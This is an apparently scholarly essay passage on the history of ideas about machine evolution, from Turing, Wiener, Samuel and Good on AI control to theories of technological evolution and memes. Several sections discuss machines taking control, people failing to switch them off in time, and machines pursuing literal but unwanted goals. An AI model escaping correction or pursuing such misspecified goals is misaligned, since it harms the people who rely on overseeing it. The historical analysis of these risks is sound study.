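In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) argued that a computer could one day pass for a person in a written conversation. He doubted that this would take more than a billion binary digits of storage, but estimated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day as he did, would need about fifty years to fill it, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

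Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt, so he proposed teaching one, seeing how well it learned, then changing it and trying again. He compared this to evolution. The program's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" takes the place of natural selection. This is artificial selection, as in dog breeding, except that an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it, whereas a breeder has to wait for one to appear. Turing therefore hoped that the process would be faster than evolution.

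In Turing's scheme, selection produces only the child machine, and education then changes that single machine. Turing suggested teaching it with rewards and punishments, which make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. These carry little information, because one yes or no can at best halve the possibilities, so picking out one behaviour from a million takes at least twenty. He therefore wanted the teacher to give orders in a language as well. He also warned that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent.

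Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and supposed that a very large number of behaviours would do so. He concluded only that random search should work well. But if many behaviours satisfy the teacher, the teacher doesn't know which one the machine has learned, and they may differ in situations the lessons didn't cover. Müller and colleagues have much the same worry about tests of present-day AI.

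An old objection to these warnings came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought that people who say this assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anybody to learn enough from the results to predict new ones. So observers can fail to predict a program that does exactly what its programmer ordered, though the programmer could still work out each result by hand. With a learning machine, even the programmer may not know what rules it has come to follow.

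In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people. He said they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), in the way described in *Erewhon*. But his reasons differ from Butler's. In Butler's treatise, owners improve their machines to keep up with competitors, whereas Turing's machines improve by learning and, because they do not die, need no descendants to carry on what they have learned.

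Turing did not explain why more intelligent machines would take control instead of giving good advice. In a BBC broadcast that May, he mentioned that people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Scholars still disagree about how much he was joking. Wiener was serious, and doubted that people would know when to turn off the power.

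### Wiener's warning

According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed cybernetics with colleagues while they were designing an anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system compares its results with its aim and corrects itself. Wiener gave an early economic warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which predicted an abrupt and final end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Farm workers had some protection because farm machines have to cope with distance, weather and varied crops, but he noted that wheat farmers had long depended on the mechanical reaper.

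A decade later, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, turned to machines that learn. He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people, he complained, inferred from this that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and so dismissed Butler's prediction. His own argument has three steps:

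1. A machine that learns can outplay the person who designed it.
2. It can act faster than people can understand and judge what it is doing.
3. People may therefore be unable to correct it in time, so before they start it they must be sure that it has the purpose they really want.

His evidence that a machine can outplay its designer came from draughts (checkers), which Arthur Samuel of IBM had programmed a computer to play. Such a program scores each legal move by adding up features such as control of squares, mobility and number of pieces, after multiplying each by a weight. Wiener later gave 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as two possible sets of weights. Suppose that two moves have these values:

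| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Control of squares | 3 | 2 |
| Mobility | 1 | 3 |
| Number of pieces | 1 | 2 |
| Total with weights 10:3:2 | 35 | 33 |
| Total with weights 9:4:4 | 35 | 38 |

A game-playing program's weights determine which move it chooses. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will always beat it. A learning program reviews its past games, works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and uses those in later games. Wiener reported that draughts programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours.

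To explain the danger of speed, he compared the operator of a fast machine to a driver who hits a wall before reacting to the sight of it. He also described patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but fall over because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, an off switch is no use to people who do not know when to use it.

Wiener thought that machines would follow instructions as literally as magic does in old stories. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which bankrupts its owner with unsold stock. He also imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for victory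 left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

The bottle factory example shows that the argument does not require a particularly fast machine, only that the owner learns of the mistake after the damage is done, in this case six months too late. Wiener recognised that a similar problem arises when the person is faster than the process. His example was science, which moves so slowly that fifty years are like a day, and no individual scientist sees enough of it to judge where it is going.

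Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their Roman masters. He thought Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer for the same reason. The comparison fits his argument less well, because slaves have aims of their own, whereas the bottle factory has only the aim its owner gave it. The press also mixed these two fears. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune*, began with the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowns because his enchanted broom keeps fetching water as he told it to, and with Frankenstein's monster, who has a grievance against his creator and turns on him.

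### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denies that a machine is a genie or has a will, and says that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he writes, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

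His own program is a good test of this. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage. The program therefore arrived at weights that Samuel had not known, although they followed from what he had put in. Samuel was right if "put in" means that the programmer's instructions determine the result, but Wiener was right if it means that the programmer knew the result.

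Wiener drew this distinction himself in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He accepted that in one sense a designer builds in everything the machine does, but he argued that Samuel could not have foreseen all of his machine's new habits, because otherwise he could have beaten it easily. That doesn't follow, since the designer of a calculator knows exactly how it multiplies and still cannot multiply as fast. The unknown weights are better evidence that Samuel could not foresee what the machine would learn.

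Wiener also made too much of Samuel's defeat by his own program. In 1960 he wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. But Samuel could stop or rewrite his program whenever he liked, and it only played draughts. Wiener later reported that Samuel, who had not been an expert, began to win again after a little more instruction and practice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's follow-up paper, describes a much improved program that still could not outplay the masters.

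Samuel's denial that machines have a will counts against the comparison with slaves, but it supports the warning about purposes, because a machine without a will has no reason to refuse a bad instruction. In the war game, the programmer intends to win on points, and sacrificing the country is a subsidiary intention that follows from this by the rules. The draughts program cannot settle this part of the dispute, because winning by the rules was exactly what Samuel wanted.

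*Governing AI Agents* (2025), which discusses the law on AI systems that act for people, cites both articles and calls the difficulty Wiener described by its present name, the alignment problem. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) considers one possible solution, building machines that choose to act morally, and finds it unrealistic. Such a machine would need something like the will that Samuel said machines lack.

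### Human critics and machine copies

Wiener wanted to keep people in the feedback loop. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he writes that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought failsafe devices were useful, but only against dangers somebody had already recognised.

He also pointed out that a machine cannot learn to succeed without a test of success. Translation lacks the clear test that draughts has. One machine could translate English into Danish, a second could translate the Danish back, and a reader could compare the result with the original. Wiener considered this test necessary but not sufficient. If the two machines made matching mistakes, for example, good English could come back from bad Danish. He therefore recommended that an expert translator keep correcting the machine.

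This remedy takes time, and the machines in Wiener's 1960 argument would act too fast to leave enough of it. It also requires people to keep paying attention. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked whether computers might get the upper hand, and Wiener answered that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

Wiener regarded natural selection as a kind of learning by a whole race, and he included a method by which machines could reproduce. To him, a machine was anything that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, so a copy was anything that responded in the same way. His method starts with an electrical machine whose insides nobody can see, and a set of simple standard devices that can imitate any such machine when mixed in the right proportions. It then takes three steps:

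1. Feed the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and the standard devices.
2. Multiply the unknown machine's output by the output of each device, and average each product over time.
3. Let these averages set the dials that control the mixture.

The mathematics depends on the choice of devices, with outputs u₁, u₂ and so on. Wiener chose devices for which the average of any output times itself is 1 and the average of any two different outputs multiplied together is 0. If the unknown machine's output is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, the average of that output times u₁ is therefore a₁, the proportion of the first device that the copy needs. Noise is a suitable input because it has some chance of resembling any possible signal.

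Von Neumann's machine follows a description of itself, whereas Wiener's method copies a machine's behaviour without one. Copying errors introduce variations, which are heritable because each copy can serve as the original for the next. But Wiener does not describe some of these machines surviving or multiplying better than others, so his account does not include natural selection. His method also needs a supply of blank machines with all their parts in place, so it is more like copying a program onto a new computer than building the computer. His warnings do not depend on this method, because even a single machine, such as the one running the bottle factory in his example, can ruin its owner.

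### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959.

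Campbell had told much the same story in *The Last Evolution*, where F-1 builds F-2, but Good offered an argument for it. In his intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better successor, so the process needs neither a population nor selection. Good also did not expect evolution to produce the first such machine. According to the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the machine's designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

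Good's argument, which Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", supports only the first round of improvement. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it, but this does not show that large improvements will continue. If every redesign raised ability by 10%, fifty redesigns would multiply it by about 117. But if the first added 10% of the original ability and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 20%. An explosion therefore depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which Good's definition does not specify.

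Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because anyone who can trust the machine's advice on how to control it already has much of that control. The Decoder's *The Coming Technological Singularity* reproduces the novelist Vernor Vinge's objection that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not design humans, so the comparison assumes that the designers' choices would make no difference.

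Good also thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He expected that someone would more likely than not build it in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Wiener had been much less eager, and called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

*TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, places Butler, Čapek, Turing, Wiener and Good in one line of people who recognised the danger, but Butler and Good describe different dangers. In Butler's argument, the danger comes from competition among many owners and machines, and a well-designed machine is little protection if worse ones drive it out. The remedy would be for competitors to agree on limits, as the Erewhonians did. In Good's argument, one machine is enough to create the danger, so safety depends on how its designers build it. Wiener's advice to get the purpose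 right before starting the machine applies directly here, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later built on this line of argument. The two dangers could occur together. If several teams built ultraintelligent machines at about the same time, even a team that had given its machine the right purpose would have to deal with the others.

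## Theories that technology itself evolves

While Butler, Wiener and Good were concerned with the future of machines, archaeologists, historians and economists have studied how tools changed in the past, and some have concluded that technology itself evolves. In their view, each new artefact is a variation on older ones, and people keep some variants and drop others, producing lines of descent whose overall course depends little on who the inventors were. Few of these writers predicted that machines would displace humanity, but their theories bear on whether anyone could steer technology away from that outcome.

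### Weapons descended from a stick

Asa Gray had only imagined boats that breed, but Augustus Pitt-Rivers, an army officer with a large collection of weapons and tools, arranged real objects in order of descent. He did this in *On the Evolution of Culture*, a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in May 1875.

One of his series starts with an oval stone tool from the early Stone Age. People later developed it into an axe blade, made first in stone and then in copper and bronze. A plain bronze blade could slip back into its handle when the axe struck something. Some makers added a ridge to stop this, and others added flanges at the sides to keep the blade from twisting. Later makers bent the flanges round the handle until they met and formed a socket. Some socketed axes have a semicircular decoration where the flanges used to be, a useless leftover like the lump on Butler's tobacco pipes.

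Another series shows Australian weapons arranged in lines that start from a plain stick. In one line the end of the stick thickens into a club, in another the middle broadens into a shield, and in a third the stick flattens and curves into a boomerang. But people used all these weapons at the same time, so the order was hypothetical, as Pitt-Rivers admitted, and some of the lines could run the other way. He put the stick first partly because he thought living Australians showed what early humans had been like. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum, he had argued in 1868 that Aboriginal people were far too primitive to have invented the returning boomerang. The axes are better evidence because archaeologists could place them in successive periods.

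Pitt-Rivers thought that much of the variation began by accident. At Cissbury, a prehistoric flint factory in Sussex, he found hundreds of axes that their makers had spoiled or left unfinished, including shapes that matched all the main types of much older tools. He inferred that early people had selected those types from their accidents rather than planned them.

Pitt-Rivers thought that ideas pass from one maker to the next and that tools are only the outward signs of those ideas. He did not think that tools literally inherit anything from one another. Each maker contributes a piece without controlling the whole, so a human being is "not the designer in the sense of an architect" but more like a bricklayer. The comparison is slightly odd, since bricklayers usually work from an architect's plan and Pitt-Rivers didn't name an architect.

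### Hammers, wheels and the people who choose them

More than a century later, the historian George Basalla set out a general theory of technological evolution in *The Evolution of Technology* (1989). Dix, a computer scientist, summarises it under four headings: diversity, continuity, novelty and selection.

Basalla illustrates diversity with the many kinds of hammer. He illustrates continuity with Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from seeds and had a predecessor in the roller gins of India. He uses this example to dispute the popular belief that lone geniuses invent machines out of nothing. Novelty comes from play and fantasy as well as from need, and Renaissance engineers filled books with ingenious machines that nobody had commissioned. Society then selects among the results, but does not always choose what looks more advanced. Much of the Middle East, for example,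 gave up wheeled transport for camels, which did not need roads.

Unlike Butler, Basalla did not think that selection makes machines better and better. *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process* (Brey, 2008) explains that Basalla also limited the comparison with biology. People create variants on purpose and choose among them for economic, military, social or cultural reasons, so the selection is artificial. Different types of artefact also combine easily, whereas different species usually do not interbreed, and nothing in the theory corresponds to a gene. Brey therefore calls the theory only "weakly" analogous to biological evolution, although it meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

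The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that a theory of technological evolution should follow techniques and the knowledge behind them, rather than artefacts. A better way of washing one's hands is a technical advance but may involve no new object, and many objects are useless without instructions. An example of a technique and the knowledge behind it is the bleeding of patients, which doctors based on the old theory that illness came from an imbalance of bodily fluids. In Mokyr's account, a technique reproduces whenever somebody uses it again or learns it from someone else.

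Mokyr's proposal that knowledge plays the role of genes is a more plausible account of inheritance, since engineers also passed on know-how with the steam engines Butler wrote about. But the analogy is loose, because people can go on using a technique after everyone has forgotten the theory that produced it.

### New machines from old parts

The economist W. Brian Arthur thought that small variations could not explain the most important inventions. In his paper *The structure of invention*, he objected that existing theories don't really explain how inventions such as radar and the turbojet come about. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argued that new technologies are combinations of existing ones. In 1912, for instance, engineers combined a vacuum tube with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible a device for generating pure radio waves, and further combinations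 led to radio broadcasting. Technologies also use newly discovered natural phenomena, which adds to the parts available for later combinations.

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested the idea with simulated logic circuits, which turn inputs of ones and zeros into outputs. At first the only component was a NAND gate, which gives a zero when both its inputs are one and otherwise gives a one. The researchers also wrote a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. The program then repeated three steps:

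1. Wire together up to a dozen existing components at random.
2. Check whether the new circuit comes closer to meeting any need than the best circuit so far, or does the same job more cheaply.
3. If it does, keep it and make it available as a single component for later circuits.

The hardest need was an 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers. It has 16 inputs, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of ones and zeros. For each combination, its nine outputs can show any of 2⁹ = 512 results. That makes 512⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different ways for such a circuit to behave, or about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴, and only one of them is correct addition. Random search would never find it, but the program did when the list included suitable simpler needs:

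| Needs on the list | Result |
|---|---|
| A broad range of logic and arithmetic | A 4-bit adder within 250,000 steps in some runs, but only after more than 675,000 in others |
| Adders and a few simple functions useful for building them | An 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps |
| The same, without the full adder | No 2-bit adder in a million steps |

A full adder handles one column of a sum, including the digit carried from the column before. When full adders earned no reward, nothing made the program keep the part it needed most. The Avida populations had failed in the same way when only the hardest operation earned a reward. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book, Arthur draws the lesson that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication.

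That lesson depends on inventors having no foresight. The simulation keeps a circuit only if it already helps with a listed need, whereas engineers can develop a part because they expect to need it later. The Manhattan Project built enormous plants to enrich uranium before enriched uranium had any other significant use. Addition is also an unusually favourable case, because long sums repeat the same simple operation. When Arthur and Polak replaced the harder needs with random ones, the program often failed to meet them.

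Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, calls the two processes in his theory, combining parts and using new phenomena, "not at all Darwinian". This fairly describes where new designs come from, since a circuit can have a dozen unrelated parents. But the program also performs selection, because it discards circuits that do worse than their rivals and builds some components into many later circuits and others into few. The list of needs sets the criteria for this selection, as a breeder would.

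### Does technology have tendencies of its own?

Two popular writers went further and treated technology as a single system with a direction of its own. The historian George Dyson took the title of Butler's letter for his book *Darwin among the Machines* (1997). He saw computers and the networks between them as a setting where software multiplies and evolves, and thought intelligence might arise across the whole network without anyone designing it. Dyson sided with nature, but added that "nature, I suspect, is on the side of the machines".

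Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word "technium" for all technology taken together, including the software and institutions that connect it. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), he argued that the technium tends to become more complex, diverse and specialised. By "wants" he meant tendencies like a plant's growth towards light, not conscious wishes.

The best evidence for such tendencies is that inventors often invent the same thing independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone with the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. Once the parts exist and enough people want the result, it may matter little whether a particular inventor succeeds. Arthur and Polak's simulation partly supports this. The same simple circuits appeared in run after run, but in different orders, and whichever came first tended to be used in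 more of the later circuits. Some complex needs went unmet. The early steps may therefore be close to inevitable even if the later ones are not.

Critics reply that talk of technology developing itself hides the people who own it and make decisions about it. Dix faults Arthur for leaving out human ingenuity. Arthur and Polak themselves note that technology can be said to create itself only if "we bracket the human activities that create new technologies". In their simulation, they wrote the list of needs, and changing it changed what evolved. In an economy, people with money or armies have much more influence over the list than others do.

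The owners of machines can also change the rules that affect whether those machines spread. The Calico Acts restricted cotton cloth in eighteenth-century Britain, and Richard Arkwright persuaded Parliament to grant an exception that made spinning cotton with his machines profitable. The mills used the labour of pauper children and cotton grown by enslaved people on American plantations. Saying that Arkwright's machines spread because they suited their environment omits that he had altered that environment and that much of the burden fell on other people.

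An evolutionary theory of technology can include the actions of individual people. *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science* (Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues, 2015) recommends explaining broad trends by how individuals vary, choose and pass on what they know. Such an explanation can include Arkwright and Parliament. People can influence the course of technology even though no inventor controls it. Independent invention shows that one inventor can usually replace another, but we can infer little from it about legislators, who can change what is profitable for every inventor at once.

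### Cornets and harps

If artefacts descend from one another as species do, researchers should be able to draw their family tree. Biologists draw such trees by comparing the features of many species and looking for the tree that requires the fewest changes. The method works because animals get nearly all their features from their parents.

The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge, who collected cornets (brass instruments like small trumpets), tried the method on them. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, reports that his first tree covered 36 instruments and 17 features. It looked more like a bush, because new features appeared on many branches at once. In 2007 Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network diagram of 39 cornets, with extra lines connecting the branches.

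The extra lines represent borrowing. In about 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the cornet, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave players a better grip. British makers adopted the change almost at once. Within a few years, makers also put the bell on the left of cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve. A tree-building program could wrongly infer a common ancestor from the shared position of the bell. Artefacts can also return from extinction. The most popular Victorian design had almost disappeared by the early twentieth century, but makers have since revived it.

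The network was made by combining several analyses and discarding some of the connecting lines, and *Cornets* objects that nobody else could repeat this method. This casts doubt on the details of the network but not on the borrowing itself, for which the surviving instruments provide evidence.

Other artefacts fit a tree better. In *African harps as units of cultural evolution* (2025), Strauch, Lecointre and colleagues compared 318 harps on 83 features and obtained a clear tree. Three large groups contained 97% of the African harps and largely matched regions of the continent. But the tree required 1,581 changes, whereas about 145 would have been enough if no feature had appeared or disappeared more than once. One detail of the tuning pegs changed 38 times. Makers may have borrowed features that recur, but they may also have had the same idea independently or worked with similar materials.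 Perhaps harps form a clearer tree than cornets because their makers learned mostly from neighbours, while cornet makers competed in an international market and could buy one another's instruments.

*Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* reports simulations of languages that borrow from one another. The shape of the language tree survived realistic levels of borrowing, although the estimated dates were less reliable. Gray, Greenhill and Ross point out that biological evolution, too, is often far from tree-like. Bacteria, for example, can pick up genes from distant relatives.

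Cornets still evolve in Lewontin's sense, because his conditions don't require lines of descent to form a tree. But they undermine the idea of separate machine species, which Butler had hoped somebody would sort into genera as naturalists sort animals. Animals normally can't acquire a useful feature from another line of descent, but a manufacturer can copy a rival's improvement within months. Collins's *The evolution of cornets* quotes a passage in which Kelly makes such borrowing central to the technium.

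Borrowing helps explain why technology can change so quickly. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich likewise argue in *The cultural evolution of technology* that culture produces well-adapted tools much faster than genetic evolution could. Borrowing also makes an unwanted feature harder to remove. Once other makers had copied the left-hand bell, for example, closing Courtois's workshop would not have got rid of it.

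## Ideas and machines as replicators

Basalla's theory of technology had no counterpart to the gene. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) had already proposed a candidate in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that genes matter to evolution because they are replicators, meaning anything that exists in successive copies. Dawkins thought that a new kind of replicator had recently appeared in human culture. He called it the meme, and his examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of making pots.

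Successful replicators last a long time (longevity), multiply quickly (fecundity), and copy themselves accurately (fidelity). Dawkins thought the lifespan of any single copy hardly matters. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would die with him, but he expected there to be copies of the song for centuries.

Dawkins also argued that natural selection ultimately benefits the replicator, not the animal or person that carries it. Bodies die, and sexual reproduction breaks up each individual's combination of genes, but a gene can persist through its copies for thousands of generations. The features that build up over that time are those that led to more copies, whether or not they helped anyone, and "benefit" here means only being copied more. In his example, a gene for celibacy would soon die out, but the idea of celibacy could spread if unmarried priests had more time to teach it to boys.

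A meme can spread without anybody preferring it. Most people sing "for the sake of auld lang syne", although Robert Burns wrote "for auld lang syne". Dawkins suggests that the "s" and "k" of "sake" carry across a noisy room, so a child who is unsure of the words picks up the wrong version. He had not tested this, but it shows how a variant might take over just because it is easier to hear.

Dawkins called the bodies that genes build "vehicles". The philosopher David Hull preferred "interactor", because bodies actively engage with their surroundings and because a replicator can have effects without an embryo developing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains the distinction. For a steam engine, the replicators are the drawings and know-how that engineers copy, and the interactor is the engine that pumps out the mine. A program in Tierra is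 both replicator and interactor. The robots in *R.U.R.* win every fight as interactors but die out because the formula, their replicator, has burned.

### How long a message can selection preserve?

Copying errors limit how much information natural selection can maintain. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in the 1970s for the first self-copying molecules. Take a message of L symbols, and let u be the chance of an error in each symbol. A copy is then perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose that the correct message leaves s copies for every one that a faulty message leaves, and that all faulty messages are equally bad. The correct version holds its own only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which gives

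maximum L ≈ ln(s)/u.

If s is 2 and u is 0.001, the limit is 0.693/0.001, or about 690 symbols. At that length half of all copies contain an error, which cancels the advantage of leaving twice as many copies. Greater accuracy raises the limit far more than a greater advantage does. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the limit ten times longer, while getting the same increase from s would mean raising it from 2 to about 1,000. With an advantage of only 1% (s = 1.01), the limit falls to about ten symbols.

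Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, recall that this limit once looked discouraging. An error rate of 1%, which they consider optimistic for early life, allows a sequence of only about 100 symbols, enough to specify a protein fragment of 33 units. But many errors are harmless. For one RNA molecule, the tolerable error rate rose from 4.2% to 14.4% when selection had to preserve only the folded shape, not the exact sequence. If a fraction λ of errors is harmless, the length limit becomes roughly ln(s)/(u(1 − λ)), so it doubles when half of all errors are harmless.

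The limit also depends on the assumption that one error is as bad as many. *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) shows that messages need not have a maximum length if each error does separate damage. Suppose that every wrong symbol reduces the number of copies by a tenth and u is again 0.001. Altenberg's equations then give about 99% correct symbols at any length, though a very long message may collect so many errors that the population dies out. Eigen's formula therefore applies best to messages that fail completely if anything is wrong, as many computer programs do.

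Digital copying makes the limit on message length almost irrelevant. If a computer made one error in every 10¹⁵ symbols, a message with a twofold advantage could be about 690 trillion symbols long. Software can also check each copy and redo any that contain errors. But near-perfect copying supplies almost no variation, which is why Ray had to add random errors to Tierra. Nearly all the variation in ordinary software comes from deliberate changes by people or programs. Accurate copying also preserves hidden flaws as reliably as improvements.

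### Does the material matter?

In "Universal Darwinism" (1983), Dawkins argued that only Darwinian selection could explain complex adaptations anywhere in the universe. Lamarckian inheritance, for example, could pass on muscles strengthened by exercise, but it would not explain why exercise strengthens muscles rather than wearing them out.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection does not depend on DNA. He described it as an algorithm, a procedure of simple steps that gives its result whenever something carries them out. Long division, another algorithm, requires no insight at any step and works equally well in pencil or ink.

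Dennett's comparison of selection with a knockout tournament shows how little an algorithm may guarantee. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers drop out, the last one left is certain to have won ten tosses in a row, but has no talent for it. Selection likewise always favours whatever gets copied most, as it did the 22-instruction programs in Tierra, but whether it produces anything clever or useful depends on which traits help things get copied.

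Dawkins's stronger claim, that only Darwinian selection can produce adaptation, looks doubtful for machines. In a talk described on the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism* page, the speaker accepts that variation and selection must occur somewhere in the history of any adapted system, but argues that neural networks adapt in an importantly different way, by changing their own configuration instead of reproducing. Training can turn a useless network into a capable one without any population of networks. Turing's child machine was to learn in this way once its designer had chosen it.

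### Blackmore's third replicator

In a 2008 lecture, the psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed that machines might start a third kind of copying, just as brains that evolved through the copying of genes had started a second, the copying of memes. *Temes* (2010) sets out her argument in three steps. First, humans became unusually good at imitation, which gave rise to memes. Second, memes and genes evolved together and made people better at imitating. Third, people built machines that store and copy information, and these are now giving rise to a replicator of their own. She first called this replicator the "teme", short for technological meme, and later the "treme".

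Her own page on the idea, Blackmore's *Tremes*, describes these replicators as piggy-backing on people.

In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Blackmore defines a teme as "information copied, varied and selected by machine", and adds that humans do not count as machines here, so machines must do all three without people. A photocopier does not qualify because it copies but doesn't vary or select. According to the Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes*, she now thinks machines meet the criterion, and one example is software at Amazon and Google that filters, varies and selects advertisements.

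A program that keeps the advertisements people click on is a weaker example than it looks, because people's clicks decide the result of the selection it carries out, much as customers' choices do in a market. Computer viruses copy themselves but fail the criterion on variation, which people supplied. Dawkins admitted in 1989 that he had once naively expected harmful self-copying programs to arise from copying errors, when in fact malicious programmers wrote them. Tierra meets all three parts of the criterion, though only inside a world that Ray built.

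In the 2009 blog post *Dreams of memes and replicator machines*, a former meme enthusiast calls Blackmore's proposal handwaving. The complaint is fair for some of her examples but not for her criterion, which a given system can meet or fail to meet. The objections to memes themselves are more serious, because her argument starts from memes.

### Copying or rebuilding

Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about fidelity, because people change ideas as they pass them on. If a storyteller gets one word in a hundred wrong and the correct version has a twofold advantage, Eigen's formula limits the story to 69 words. Dawkins answered the fidelity problem by defining the meme as the part of an idea shared by everyone who understands it. But this makes the copying accurate by definition, since any difference between two people's versions is excluded from the meme.

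The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people often don't copy ideas at all. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that one item can cause another that is nearly identical without the second inheriting its form from the first. A student taking lecture notes corrects the lecturer's spelling mistakes, using knowledge the student already had. Sperber also imagines a chain of people who each redraw the previous person's picture. A meaningless squiggle soon changes beyond recognition, but a five-pointed star remains a star, because each person recognises it and draws another.

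Ideas can still evolve when people rebuild them in this way. If people reliably redraw stars as stars and squares as squares, rebuilding works like error correction, so the two shapes persist as distinct variants and one can spread at the other's expense. If people turn every shape into a star, however, no variation is left for selection to act on. Scott-Phillips, who ran Sperber's thought experiment as a real experiment, notes that most researchers on cultural evolution accept that people rebuild ideas but disagree about how much this matters for explaining culture.

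Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading researchers in that field, argue that cultural evolution does not need replicators. Suppose that potters' jars average 20 cm in height, but the potters who attract apprentices make jars that average 24 cm. If the apprentices' jars exceed the old average by only half as much as their masters' jars do, the next generation's jars average 22 cm. No apprentice has copied a jar exactly, yet selection has made the average jar taller. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith draws the same conclusion for evolution in general, and treats exact replication as a special case. A defender of replicators can answer that loose copying can shift an average but cannot preserve a long and intricate design, for which Eigen's limit still matters.

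The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that researchers have by and large abandoned memetics, the study of memes, and taken some of its insights into other theories of culture, such as Boyd and Richerson's. They never settled what counts as one meme. Dawkins wondered whether a whole symphony was one meme, or each movement, or each phrase. By 1989 he described his designs on human culture as "modest almost to vanishing point", and said he had mainly wanted to show that genes are not the only possible replicators.

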